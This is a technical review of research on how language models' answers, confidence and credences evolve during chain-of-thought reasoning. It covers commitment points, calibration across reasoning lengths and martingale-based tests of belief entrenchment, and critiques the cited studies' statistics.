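Averaged over many questions, accuracy often rises gradually during the chain of thought. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut chains from three Qwen3 and two gpt-oss models at every tenth of their length and measured the probability of each answer letter at each cut. Across the five models, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 31–42% without reasoning to 49–73% with the full chain. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, it rose from 40–50% to 61–79%. Accuracy rose fastest in the last 40% of the chain.

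The gains depended mainly on the content of the chains. The full chains raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points, while equally long sequences of random tokens changed it by −4 to +4 points. Reasoning about a different question raised accuracy by at most 3 points and sometimes lowered it substantially. Shuffling the tokens of the correct chain left a gain of 0.3 to 11 points, perhaps because important words or numbers remained.

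A smooth average can come from chains that each jump suddenly. If ten chains each jump from 0.2 to 0.9 at a different tenth of their length, the average rises by 0.07 per tenth and passes through 0.55, a value no single chain ever has. The gradual curves for GPQA-Diamond could therefore come from sudden jumps, and a researcher has to look at individual chains to find out. For this reason, gradual drift has the weakest support of the four shapes, although some chains contain stretches of steady progress.

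Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that distilled models' confidence in their final answer often rose sharply near the end of the chain, frequently at the last step. They take this as a sign that the model needed the entire chain. But if the last step states a conclusion, some of the rise may come from the model copying it.

Probes can also make a model seem to settle on an answer later than it does. In *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, probes on Gemma-3 27B performed near chance until the last 40 tokens of chains that averaged 260 tokens, and matched the model's accuracy only in the last 10. Each probe used a single token, so it may have missed an earlier signal. The same may be true of the probes in the Qwen1.5 experiment.

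### Repeated reversals

In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues at Apple (2026) tracked the model's chance of success rather than its confidence. They define the potential of a partial chain as the probability that the model will reach the correct answer if it continues from there. They estimated it from 128 continuations at each point, which gives a standard error of at most 4.4 percentage points.

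The analysis covers only chains that reached the correct answer, on AIME 2024 competition mathematics problems that the model did not always solve. An "insight" is a sharp rise in potential over a short stretch, and a "tangent" is a sharp fall. A "late spike" is a rise near the end after the potential has stayed close to zero. One chain can show several of these features.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Insights | Tangents | Late spike | Never falls notably |
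|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 40% | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 62% | 9.5% | 14% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 46% | 33% | 6% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 37% | 40% | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | 55% | 41% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 36% | 18% | 0% | 36% |

For every model, even correct chains had a notable fall in potential more than half the time. Bachmann and colleagues say that tangents are more common in reasoning models because these models tend to abandon a correct answer and explore flawed alternatives. The table supports this only within the Qwen family. Llama-3.1-70B, which is not a reasoning model, had tangents in 40% of its chains, more than twice the share for Qwen3-32B.

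In one chain, Qwen2.5-7B made steady progress until a tangent lowered the potential. The potential recovered when the model identified the problem's symmetry in x and y, and rose again when the model found the root of a cubic equation. It later rose at a calculation that looks easy to a human reader, so the text doesn't always show how hard a step is for a model.

Late spikes usually came from lucky guesses rather than insight. In one chain, Qwen3-0.6B settled on the correct answer at the very end, after a long tangent, while writing that its reasoning did not support that answer.

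Keeping only correct chains makes the average potential rise even if reasoning does not make the model more likely to succeed. Suppose the potential is 0.5 and the next step takes it to 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability. Across all chains, the average is still 0.5. But 80% of the chains that succeed passed through 0.8, so their average after the step is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The falls in the table are more informative than the rises because they occurred despite this selection.

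Forced answers reverse too, often very briefly. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* reports about three brief flips per chain across the Qwen3 models on multiple-choice and numerical questions. In each flip, the answer changed for up to three steps and then returned to its earlier value. The paper treats these flips as noise, which is reasonable for deciding when to stop a chain, but a flip lasting three steps could also be a hypothesis that the model tested and rejected.

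Ballon and colleagues found some lasting reversals. Models answered 7 to 11% of GPQA-Diamond questions correctly before reasoning but incorrectly afterward, compared with 4 to 5% on MMLU-Pro. In the arithmetic experiments of *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, models often answered correctly straight from the prompt, became less able to do so partway through the chain, and settled on the correct answer only late.

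### What happens when the text backtracks

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "but" and appear to reconsider. Scalena and colleagues found that such words open sentences about as often after the commitment boundary as before it, so a reader can't use them to tell whether the model has settled on an answer.

Boppana and colleagues had a language model label three kinds of event in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU chains: backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations. Chains in which the probe was confident throughout had 0.020 of these events per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. The confident chains therefore had 44% as many events per step as the rest, which does not fit the claim in the paper's abstract that the events occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief.

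The timing was even less consistent. The researchers looked for changes of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's leading answer and checked for labelled events within ten steps. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU chains, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a change as at other times. This did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and in gpt-oss-120b the events tended to come before the changes. The results also varied with the window size and the threshold.

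In individual chains, the probe's prediction can still closely match the text. On a question about the output of a print statement in Python 3, DeepSeek-R1 at first reasoned as if the code were Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the wrong option reached 90%. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the two versions. The text and the probe's prediction then moved to the correct option at about the same time.

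### How much reasoning could a developer cut?

Once a model has settled on an answer, a developer can stop the chain and save the remaining computation. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to detect when the forced answer had reached its final value. Their abstract reports that this reduces computation by up to 55%. That figure is the median for Gemma on MATH-500, and Qwen3-14B matched it on another dataset. On MATH-500, however, the Gemma probe fired too early in 16% of chains and never fired in 25%.

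Stopping gpt-oss-20b's reasoning early lowered its accuracy. On MATH-500, stopping at the first signal saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the full chain's accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On logic puzzles, early stopping saved only 6% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%.

Boppana and colleagues obtained larger savings from DeepSeek-R1 by using the probe's prediction as the answer. They kept 97% of the original accuracy while saving 68% of the tokens on MMLU and 50% on GPQA-Diamond. For Qwen3-4B, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* found an average of 760 tokens after the last change of answer. Its stopping rules could save about 500 of them, with a 2% drop in accuracy. The last change can only be identified once the chain is complete, so a rule applied during the reasoning can't achieve the full saving.

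### Questions that never reach certainty

Nearly all of these experiments use questions with a fixed right answer. *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues, 2025) cut chains short and asked the model directly for its confidence, but it too used logical problems. On such questions, the probability of the final answer normally approaches 1 by the end of the chain, because the chain has stated or implied that answer, whereas a forecast of the dock strike may reasonably end at 0.7.

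The usual definitions do not work for such a forecast. A stable credence of 0.7 never passes a threshold of 0.8. The largest rise is also uninformative if every rise is small. Suppose a model starts at 0.30 and finds three considerations, each of which multiplies the odds by 1.5. Its credence rises to 0.39, 0.49 and then 0.59. The formula for the commitment boundary would pick out one of these steps, although the credence rose gradually.

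For uncertain questions, a better test of whether the model has settled is how much its final credences vary across branches from the same prefix. In the dock strike example, the final credences had a standard deviation of 0.20, so the model had not yet settled. If the model later adds a sentence about the port's history and every branch from that point ends with a credence between 0.78 and 0.82, its belief has settled even though the strike's outcome remains uncertain.

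The spread across continuations will not reach zero if the model's reports are noisy. A researcher can estimate that noise by asking the model for an immediate number several times after the complete chain. As far as this method can detect, the belief has settled at the first prefix where continuations vary no more than those repeated reports, provided the spread stays low at later prefixes.

Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that credences can remain unsettled for longer than answers to mathematics problems. The intraclass correlation was about 0.5, so roughly half of the variance remained after a complete first round of reasoning. Some of that variance was noise, however, and the total spread may have been too small to matter in practice.

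An agent's decisions are closer to the uncertain case, because it has to act without knowing what will follow. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* tracked which move, such as "right" or "down", agents preferred as they reasoned. They typically settled on a move around the middle of the chain. The chance that the preference would change at the next point tested fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last tenth.

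A model can settle on an action well before its credence stops changing. If it screens a patient whenever it estimates the risk at more than 10%, it will make the same choice at 30% as at 60%. Its decision may be final after one sentence while its risk estimate keeps changing, so a researcher who records only decisions would miss most of the deliberation.

Forecasting chains may still contain sudden jumps. A model might choose a comparison group, such as earlier strikes at the same port, and base most of its estimate on it. It might also write a tentative "about 60%" and then stay close to that number. An average over forecasts could hide such jumps just as easily as an average over mathematics problems, so researchers would need to look for them in many individual chains. They would also need to check whether the model was only copying an estimate it had already written.

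## Does stated confidence become more accurate as the reasoning goes on?

On factual questions, reasoning models state more accurate confidence as their chain of thought gets longer, mainly because they become less overconfident. The evidence for this is the most direct test so far, which cut chains at successive points. Results are less favorable in studies that vary how much a model may reason or compare its long chains with its short ones, but those studies don't follow a belief as it changes.

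### Three comparisons

| Comparison | What stays the same | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Points within one chain | The question and the earlier reasoning | How confidence changes as the chain grows |
| Different reasoning budgets | The question | Whether a model that may reason longer ends up better calibrated |
| Longer and shorter chains | The model | Whether a long chain is a sign of trouble |

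A model writes a new chain of thought for each reasoning budget, so its long chain doesn't continue its short one. Comparisons of longer and shorter chains also usually involve different questions, and harder questions tend to produce longer chains.

Most of these studies measure the model's stated confidence in its own answer, which is different from its credence in a fixed claim. Suppose a model is 60% confident in option A and, after more reasoning, 60% confident in option B. Its confidence in its answer is unchanged, but its credence in A has fallen from 60% to at most 40%. *CALIBER* (2026) adds that confidence before reasoning is about whether the model can solve the question, while confidence afterward is about whether a particular answer is right. It therefore uses a different training target for each.

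### Confidence along one chain

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, test factual recall, and the other four contain harder multiple-choice questions. After answering, each model assessed its own reasoning and chose one of ten confidence bands, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

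They scored the results with expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score and AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so assigning confidence at random would score 0.5 on average.

By the paper's count, the reasoning model did better on all three measures in 33 of 36 settings. The full results show a fourth exception, because R1-Distill-Qwen has a slightly worse ECE than its counterpart on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro. QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode also have identical results, to the last digit, on all six datasets, so one set is probably a copying error. With the fourth exception included and one of the identical sets removed, the count is 26 of 30, still a clear advantage.

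Yoon and colleagues cut each chain at every tenth of its length, from 0% to 100%, and made the model state an answer and its confidence at each cut. They used only the two factual datasets, where stopping early changes accuracy relatively little, and then fitted a straight line to each measure. The table shows the slopes on TriviaQA for three of the four pairs. The slopes appear to be per tenth of the chain, since that fits the scores reported with no chain and with a full one.

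| Model | Accuracy | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.000 | +0.004 | +0.002 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | +0.003 | −0.007 | +0.008 |
| GLM-4 | +0.007 | −0.003 | 0.000 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | +0.009 | −0.016 | +0.026 |
| Qwen3, non-thinking mode | +0.003 | +0.004 | −0.001 |
| Qwen3, thinking mode (reasoning) | +0.004 | −0.005 | +0.005 |

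Most of the trends for reasoning models were statistically significant, but the ECE trend for Qwen3 in thinking mode was not. Non-reasoning models mostly showed no significant trend, and some of the significant trends were toward worse calibration. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) ran a smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 school mathematics problems and also found that confidence based on token probabilities became less well calibrated at later steps.

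Some of the improvement comes from more accurate answers rather than better confidence estimates. GLM-Z1's slope implies that its accuracy rose by about 9 percentage points over the chain. If an overconfident model becomes more accurate while its confidence stays the same, its expected calibration error (ECE) falls by the same amount, so the rise in accuracy could explain more than half of GLM-Z1's 0.16 improvement in ECE.

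The gain in accuracy explains much less of the improvement in calibration for R1-Distill-Qwen. Its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 69.7% without reasoning to 72.7% with the full chain, while its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.042. ECE is always at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence after the full chain was at most 76.9%. If the model was overconfident in every confidence band before reasoning, its average confidence then was 84.7%, and the chain would have lowered it by at least 7.8 points. In the experiments on when models settle on an answer, the probability of the final answer usually rose along the chain, but those experiments measured token probabilities rather than stated confidence and used other kinds of question.

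The starting point may exaggerate the trend, because the confidence a reasoning model is forced to state before it has done any reasoning may be a placeholder, like many early forced answers. Ordinary models often answer at once, which may partly explain why only the reasoning models improved. However, the improvement continued gradually after the first tenth of the reasoning.

### Bands, numbers and hesitations

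Reasoning models lose part of their calibration advantage when they have to write a probability, as in Smolin and Wilder's branching experiments, instead of choosing a confidence band. With written probabilities, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.184, close to the 0.195 of its non-reasoning counterpart. On NonambigQA, three of the four reasoning models tested had a slightly or clearly worse ECE than their counterparts. All four still had a better AUROC on both datasets, meaning that their stated confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones.

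The format may also help explain a conflicting result. In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) asked for confidence as a percentage and tested one of the same model pairs on two other factual datasets. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was worse calibrated than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on both, with an ECE of 0.702 against 0.623 on SimpleQA and 0.483 against 0.438 on FreshQA. The questions were also much harder, with both models answering fewer than 8% of the SimpleQA questions correctly.

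The two models also attempted different questions, and the calibration scores cover only attempted questions. Across both datasets, the ordinary model declined to answer 2,492 times and the reasoning model 76 times. But the reasoning model was somewhat worse calibrated even on the questions that both attempted. On graduate-level science questions, the reasoning model was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.217 compared with 0.411 for the ordinary model.

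An average trend also doesn't show why confidence changes. In one of Yoon and colleagues' examples, R1-Distill-Qwen gives Cleisthenes as the founder of the Athenian council of 500 at every point. Its confidence rises when the reasoning adds a supporting fact, falls when it brings up Pericles, and rises again when it rules him out.

A model's stated confidence does not always fall when it expresses doubt in its own reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) measured confidence just before and just after two 4-billion-parameter vision-language models expressed such doubt, with the answer held fixed. Confidence did not systematically fall in either model, and for Qwen3-VL-4B the two readings were within 0.02 of each other in 78.5% of cases. These models may not represent larger text models, but the results show that a written hesitation is not reliable evidence of a change in stated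 confidence.

### Removing the detours

Yoon and colleagues tested which parts of the reasoning matter by removing material from R1-Distill-Qwen's chains and asking for the answer and confidence again. In one condition, they cut off the passage in which the model assesses its confidence. In another, GPT-4.1 removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". In a third, GPT-4.1 removed backtracking and alternatives, leaving only the parts that directly support the final answer.

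| Chain on TriviaQA | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 |
| Without the confidence assessment | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases of uncertainty | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 |
| Without backtracking and alternatives | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 |
| No chain | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 |

Removing backtracking and alternatives had the largest effect on ECE, which became slightly worse than with no chain. On NonambigQA, ECE rose from 0.195 to 0.341, close to the 0.359 without a chain. But the shortened chains kept about half of the AUROC gain on TriviaQA and more than four fifths on NonambigQA, so even one-sided reasoning helps the model distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

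Yoon and colleagues conclude that "slow thinking", their term for exploring and revising, produces better calibration. Their ablation supports a narrower claim, because it doesn't separate the act of reconsidering from the doubts and counterarguments that reconsidering adds to the text. When GPT-4.1 removed the backtracking, it also removed the evidence against the final answer, and anyone who reads only the arguments for an answer will tend to be more confident in it. In the paper's example, about the Danish Order of the Elephant, the shortened chain also lost every expression of doubt.

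Phrases of uncertainty in the reasoning have their own effect on stated confidence, mainly on how closely its percentages match the model's accuracy. Without these phrases, the model almost always chose 95% or 65%. It was usually right at 95% and usually wrong at 65%, so its AUROC improved. Its Brier score barely changed, but its ECE more than doubled. The model may partly set its confidence by repeating the doubts it has already written.

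Non-reasoning models also improved when their prompts included three of R1-Distill-Qwen's chains as examples, so the benefit doesn't require special training for long reasoning. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. Qwen2.5-Instruct improved less, from an ECE of 0.135 to 0.091, with no change in accuracy. But making the chain longer is not enough, since calibration did not reliably improve further when the researchers added "Wait," to the end of finished chains to make the models continue.

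### Larger budgets for the same question

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) argue in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that larger reasoning budgets can make models overconfident. In their "hypothesis lock-in" account, a model adopts an answer at the start, and later text is increasingly likely to support it. Confidence then rises while the chance of being right stays the same. They prove this for a simplified model in which the first guess alone determines whether the answer is correct, so reasoning cannot correct mistakes.

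The experiment used 47 trick questions, each run with three random seeds. The prompt set one of four reasoning budgets, from "answer directly" to an instruction to try several approaches and check the work. Only Llama-3.1-8B was run at all four budgets. Llama-3.3-70B was run only without reasoning, so its results don't show the effect of a larger budget.

| Budget for Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Reported ECE |
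|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 0.015 |

These results do not support the claim in the paper's title. Overconfidence was highest without reasoning and lowest with the largest reasoning budget, at half the level. Accuracy rose by 28 points, while average confidence, calculated as accuracy plus the reported overconfidence, rose by only 3. Ten of the 11 confident errors listed in the paper come from the condition without reasoning.

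The reported ECE values can't be right if they come from the same responses. ECE has to be at least as large as the overall gap between confidence and accuracy, so the condition without reasoning must have an ECE of at least 0.493, not 0.044. The rise in ECE with a light budget, which is the paper's main evidence for drift, therefore doesn't support that conclusion.

Only 574 of the 1,368 responses were usable. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that a model may be more likely to give an unusable response when it is uncertain, and that this could differ between budgets. The study did not control for the wording of the prompts, and telling a model to check its work may change how it expresses confidence as well as how long it reasons. The study shows at most that one small model stays close to 100% confident on trick questions, however long it reasons.

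Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) provide better evidence for the same concern in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. They gave models 300 statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports and asked them to recover the hidden confidence label, from "low" to "very high", that scientists had assigned to each. As they increased Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking budget, a direct limit in tokens, the model increasingly overstated the scientists' confidence. They found a similar problem when the model had to classify substances by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

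Calibration here means agreement with the experts' labels. The model estimates how strong other people consider the evidence to be, but gives no probability that its own answer is right. These estimates still bear on credences, because a model that overestimates the strength of evidence will probably overstate its credence in the claim. But comparing budgets shows only the final estimates of separate chains, so the estimates could have risen gradually during longer reasoning, or the model could have approached the question differently from the start.

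### Longer and shorter chains

Zeng and colleagues also grouped answers to two sets of science questions by chain length. Accuracy and confidence were both lower for longer chains, especially with DeepSeek-R1. Expected calibration error (ECE) showed no clear trend below 10,000 tokens and rose modestly above that for the smaller models.

Differences in question difficulty could produce this pattern even if every extra sentence of reasoning helped. Suppose a model answers easy questions in 2,000 tokens and hard ones in 12,000. During the chain, its accuracy rises from 85% to 90% on the easy questions and from 30% to 50% on the hard ones. A comparison of only the finished chains would show accuracy falling from 90% to 50% as length increases, even though accuracy rose more during the longer chains.

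The lower confidence on long chains is still useful to a reader as some warning that the model is having difficulty. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher could sample many chains per question and compare long and short ones on the same question. Even then, a chain might be long because it went wrong early.

### Which answer, and how much room for the others?

Confidence in a single answer doesn't show how a model divides the remaining probability among the other answers. Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using questions people disagree about. For each item in the MNLI and SNLI datasets, 100 annotators judged whether a short text makes a statement true, makes it false or leaves it undetermined. The researchers compared the votes with a model's distribution over the three options.

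They had seven reasoning models write chains, then gave each model's chains to all seven models, making 49 combinations of writer and reader. For each combination, they calculated accuracy against the annotators' majority and how closely the model's distribution and ranking of the options matched the annotators'. They then split the variation between combinations into a part due to the chain, a part due to the reader, and an unexplained remainder.

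| Measure | MNLI: chain | MNLI: reader | SNLI: chain | SNLI: reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the top answer | 99.5% | 0.1% | 98.6% | 0.2% |
| Ranking of the options | 13.1% | 71.1% | 3.3% | 81.7% |
| Similarity of the distributions | 8.7% | 83.3% | 22.2% | 67.7% |

Models given the same chain reached nearly the same accuracy, but each still tended to rank the options in its own way. Chen and colleagues describe the reasoning as a strong decision-maker and a weak "distribution calibrator". In their abstract, they attribute over 80% of the ranking to the model, but that figure holds for SNLI and not for MNLI.

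The chain had little influence on the top answer until late in the reasoning. Halfway through the MNLI chains, it accounted for only 4.3% of the variation in accuracy. This rose to 65.2% after nine tenths and 99.5% at the end. The researchers point out that chains often end by stating a conclusion, so a reader may just be repeating it. The differences in accuracy were also fairly small, since the models' final accuracy on MNLI after their own chains ranged only from 60.9% to 68.9%.

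The distribution result is weaker than the ranking result because of how the researchers calculated probabilities. They divided each option's raw score by the sum of the scores instead of using the usual exponential formula. Scores of 20, 18 and 17 normally give probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%, but this method gives 36%, 33% and 31%. Adding 20 to every score would leave the normal probabilities unchanged but move these closer together. Models with different typical score levels would therefore appear to have different distributions, whatever they read. This doesn't affect the ranking, because the order of the scores stays the same.

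A yes-or-no claim has only two possible answers, so the top answer determines the whole ranking. In a third dataset with two options, the chain accounted for 99.4% of the variation in both accuracy and ranking. If this result carries over to stated credences, the chain would determine whether the model's credence ends above or below 0.5, while its distance from 0.5 would depend more on the model's general tendencies.

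Suppose two models are given the same chain of reasoning about the dock strike, which concludes that the strike will probably end in time. One then outputs a probability of 0.65 and the other 0.9. If 70% of such strikes end in time, the first model's expected Brier score is 0.21 and the second's is 0.25. A forecaster who always says 0.5 would also score 0.25, so the second model followed the reasoning but scored no better than that forecaster.

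Averaging many chains from the second model would not fix this, because they would all share its habit. Smolin and Wilder's branching experiments can't reveal such a habit either, because each compares chains within a single model. They found that the prefix accounts for about half of the variance in a model's credences on one case, but the choice of model could also have a large effect. A researcher could separate the two effects by having several models state numerical credences after the same chains.

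### Forecasts and scientific claims

Recent work suggests that training, like reasoning, can improve calibration. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) gave models evidence about scientific hypotheses and scored their credences. Without additional training, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3 all had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of 0.5. Qwen3 did better with thinking than without it, but training that rewarded accurate probabilities removed this difference. The improvement in calibration carried over to new fields, but the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not.

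A forecasting model also seems to gain little from its chain of thought. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster, a model trained with reinforcement learning to predict real events from news articles in its prompt. When they forced the 32-billion-parameter version to answer before any reasoning, it mostly gave the same answer as it did after a full chain. They conclude that both the forecast and the confidence are largely fixed before the chain begins. They also used the spread of these early answers to decide which questions needed further reasoning, which cut generated tokens by 30 to 47% without lowering accuracy.

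The early confidence may still have been inaccurate. The 8-billion-parameter version was overconfident, and a probe on its activations during the chain gave much better calibrated probabilities than the model stated. The activations therefore contained information about likely errors that the stated confidence did not reflect.

The forecaster had already trained on tens of thousands of similar questions, which may have taught it to do immediately what a general-purpose model would have to work out in writing. Some of the researchers also work for the company that makes the forecaster. The questions asked for short open-ended answers, such as a name, so the results don't show how a model's credence in one fixed event would change during the chain of thought.

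## Are the changes in belief predictable in advance?

Changes in belief during a chain of thought seem partly predictable. In the most direct test so far, credences tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. However, a separate model assigned those credences by reading the reasoning, so they may differ from those the reasoning models would have stated themselves. Branching from a shared prefix could test the models' own credences.

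### Why a foreseeable change should already have happened

A martingale is a fair game, as *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) explains. Given everything that has happened so far, a player's expected holdings after the next round equal the player's present holdings. A reasoner's credences have the martingale property if they behave in the same way:

E[later credence | everything known now] = present credence

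Suppose a forecaster gives the dock strike a 0.60 chance of ending in time. She is about to look up whether the port's last strike ended soon after mediation, and she thinks it is equally likely that it did or didn't. If it did, her credence will rise to 0.80, and if it didn't, her credence will fall to 0.40. The average is 0.60, so her present credence is consistent with her expectations. If she expected to move to either 0.80 or 0.50 instead, the average would be 0.65, and her credence should already be 0.65 before she looks anything up.

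The property constrains only the average change. A credence of 0.60 can have a 90% chance of rising to 0.65 if it also has a 10% chance of falling to 0.15. So a rise in the model's credence in nine chains out of ten is not enough to establish a violation.

This standard is harder to apply to reasoning that brings in no new facts. An ideal reasoner would already have drawn every conclusion from the briefing, so its credence would not change. For a reasoner with limited time, the result of an unfinished calculation is like evidence it has not yet seen. For example, before multiplying 4,817 by 6,293, a credence of about 0.1 that the third digit of the product is 3 is sensible. Afterward the credence should be 1, because the product is 30,313,381. Someone who already knew the product could predict this rise, but the reasoner could not. If it considered all ten possible digits, nine credences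 would fall from 0.1 to 0 and one would rise from 0.1 to 1, for an average change of zero. A fair test of a limited reasoner is whether its changes in credence average zero over many cases that look alike to it beforehand.

The test also requires the claim to stay the same throughout, so it does not apply to a model's confidence in whatever its current answer is. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* points out that useful computation can predictably raise the chance that a model's current answer is correct, which is not a fault in the model. A credence that stays at the same wrong value has the martingale property because it never changes, but it is not useful.

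### The Martingale Score

He and colleagues test the property with a regression across many questions:

change in credence = β₁ × prior credence + β₀ + error

He and colleagues call β₁ the Martingale Score. It should be zero, apart from sampling error, if the credences have the martingale property. A positive score means that high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, which they interpret as belief entrenchment, a systematic tendency to update in favor of existing leanings. For example, if β₁ is 0.10 and β₀ is −0.05, then on average a credence of 0.80 rises by 0.03, one of 0.20 falls by 0.03, and one of 0.50 does not change.

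The researchers asked six models to think step by step: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4o, as the judge, then read each chain and estimated the probability of the claim after every step. The tasks covered three domains. The first was forecasting, with questions from the websites Metaculus and Polymarket. The second used posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. In the third, the models decided whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model worked with no special instruction, an instruction to be critical of its own opinion, and an instruction to argue only for its existing belief, which gives 54 combinations of model, domain and instruction.

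The score was positive in 51 of the 54, and 48 of those positive scores were statistically significant on their own.

| Domain | Positive scores | Average score reported |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 18 of 18 | 0.037 |
| Paper acceptance | 15 of 18 | 0.086 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 18 of 18 | 0.103 |

The reported average for paper acceptance is 0.086, but the 18 individual scores average 0.057. The average is 0.086 only if the three negative scores are left out or counted as positive. All three occurred when the researchers told the model to argue only for its existing belief. They intended this instruction as an extreme case of entrenchment, so it should have produced some of the highest scores.

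The scores look small because each describes a single step of reasoning. If the score were 0.05 at every step and the center stayed at 0.50, eight steps would multiply a credence's distance from 0.50 by 1.05^8, or about 1.5, so a credence of 0.70 would end at about 0.80.

Telling models to be critical of their own opinions made little difference. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, had significantly lower scores than the others. He and colleagues also had two copies of a model debate each question. None of the 18 debate scores on forecasting differed significantly from zero. But on paper acceptance, 13 of the 18 were higher than the corresponding chain-of-thought scores, so debate does not reliably remove the pattern.

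In forecasting, combinations with larger Martingale Scores also had worse Brier scores. On the trend line for chain-of-thought forecasts, a Martingale Score of zero corresponds to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, which is the score of a forecaster who always predicts 0.5. At a Martingale Score of 0.04, the models did worse than that forecaster. He et al. conclude that entrenchment harms accuracy.

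They call this relationship causal, but their evidence does not establish that. They compared different models and instructions and adjusted statistically for those differences, but did not change entrenchment while holding everything else fixed. They also used the absolute value of the Martingale Score, so a tendency to move back toward the middle counts the same as entrenchment. They found no such relationship for paper acceptance, possibly because acceptance decisions are a noisy standard of truth.

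### What else could produce a positive score?

A positive score can also come from a cautious first credence followed by sound reasoning. This objection and the others below apply textbook statistics to He and colleagues' design and do not come from their paper or any other cited work.

Suppose a model starts at 0.70 on half of its claims and 0.30 on the rest, then moves to 0.80 and 0.20 after reasoning. The slope over the whole chain is 0.10/0.20, or 0.5. Two very different situations can produce this slope.

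| Share of claims that are true in each half | Brier score before reasoning | Brier score after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.25 | 0.28 |

In the top row, the first credences were too close to 0.5 and reasoning corrected them. In the bottom row, the first credences were already too extreme and reasoning made them worse. Both models violate the martingale property, but only the second is becoming harmfully entrenched. Researchers can distinguish the two only by comparing the credences with outcomes.

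The forecasting data contain signs of both situations. Updates tended to move slightly toward the true outcome, except when the model was told to argue only for its existing belief. But Brier scores were around 0.25, which does not suggest that credences started out too cautious and ended up well calibrated. The r/ChangeMyView data, which had the highest average score, have no outcomes to compare with.

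Random error in the prior credence has the opposite effect and pushes the score down. If a measurement puts the prior credence 0.05 too high, the change that follows looks 0.05 too small. Errors therefore create a negative relationship between the measured prior and the measured change. Let β be the true slope and λ the reliability of the prior credence, meaning the share of its variance across cases that is real rather than error. Then

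measured slope = βλ − (1 − λ)

With a true slope of 0.10 and a reliability of 0.95, the measured slope is 0.095 − 0.05, or 0.045. With the same true slope, the measured slope falls to zero at a reliability of about 0.91. Because this kind of random error lowers the measured slope, it cannot explain the positive scores, and the true slopes may be larger than the measured ones. It could explain some of the slightly negative debate scores.

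The formula assumes that the errors before and after a step are independent. GPT-4o filled in all the credences for a chain in one response, so an error at one step may have carried over to the next. If an error carries over in full, it cancels out of the change, and the measured slope is then βλ, or 0.095 in the example.

A more serious problem is that the judge's scores describe how GPT-4o's own credence changes as it reads, because the prompt asked for its assessment as an independent observer. A one-sided argument can persuade a reader even if the writer's credence never changed. This is plausible because Boppana and colleagues found many chains in which a model's eventual answer was already predictable at the start.

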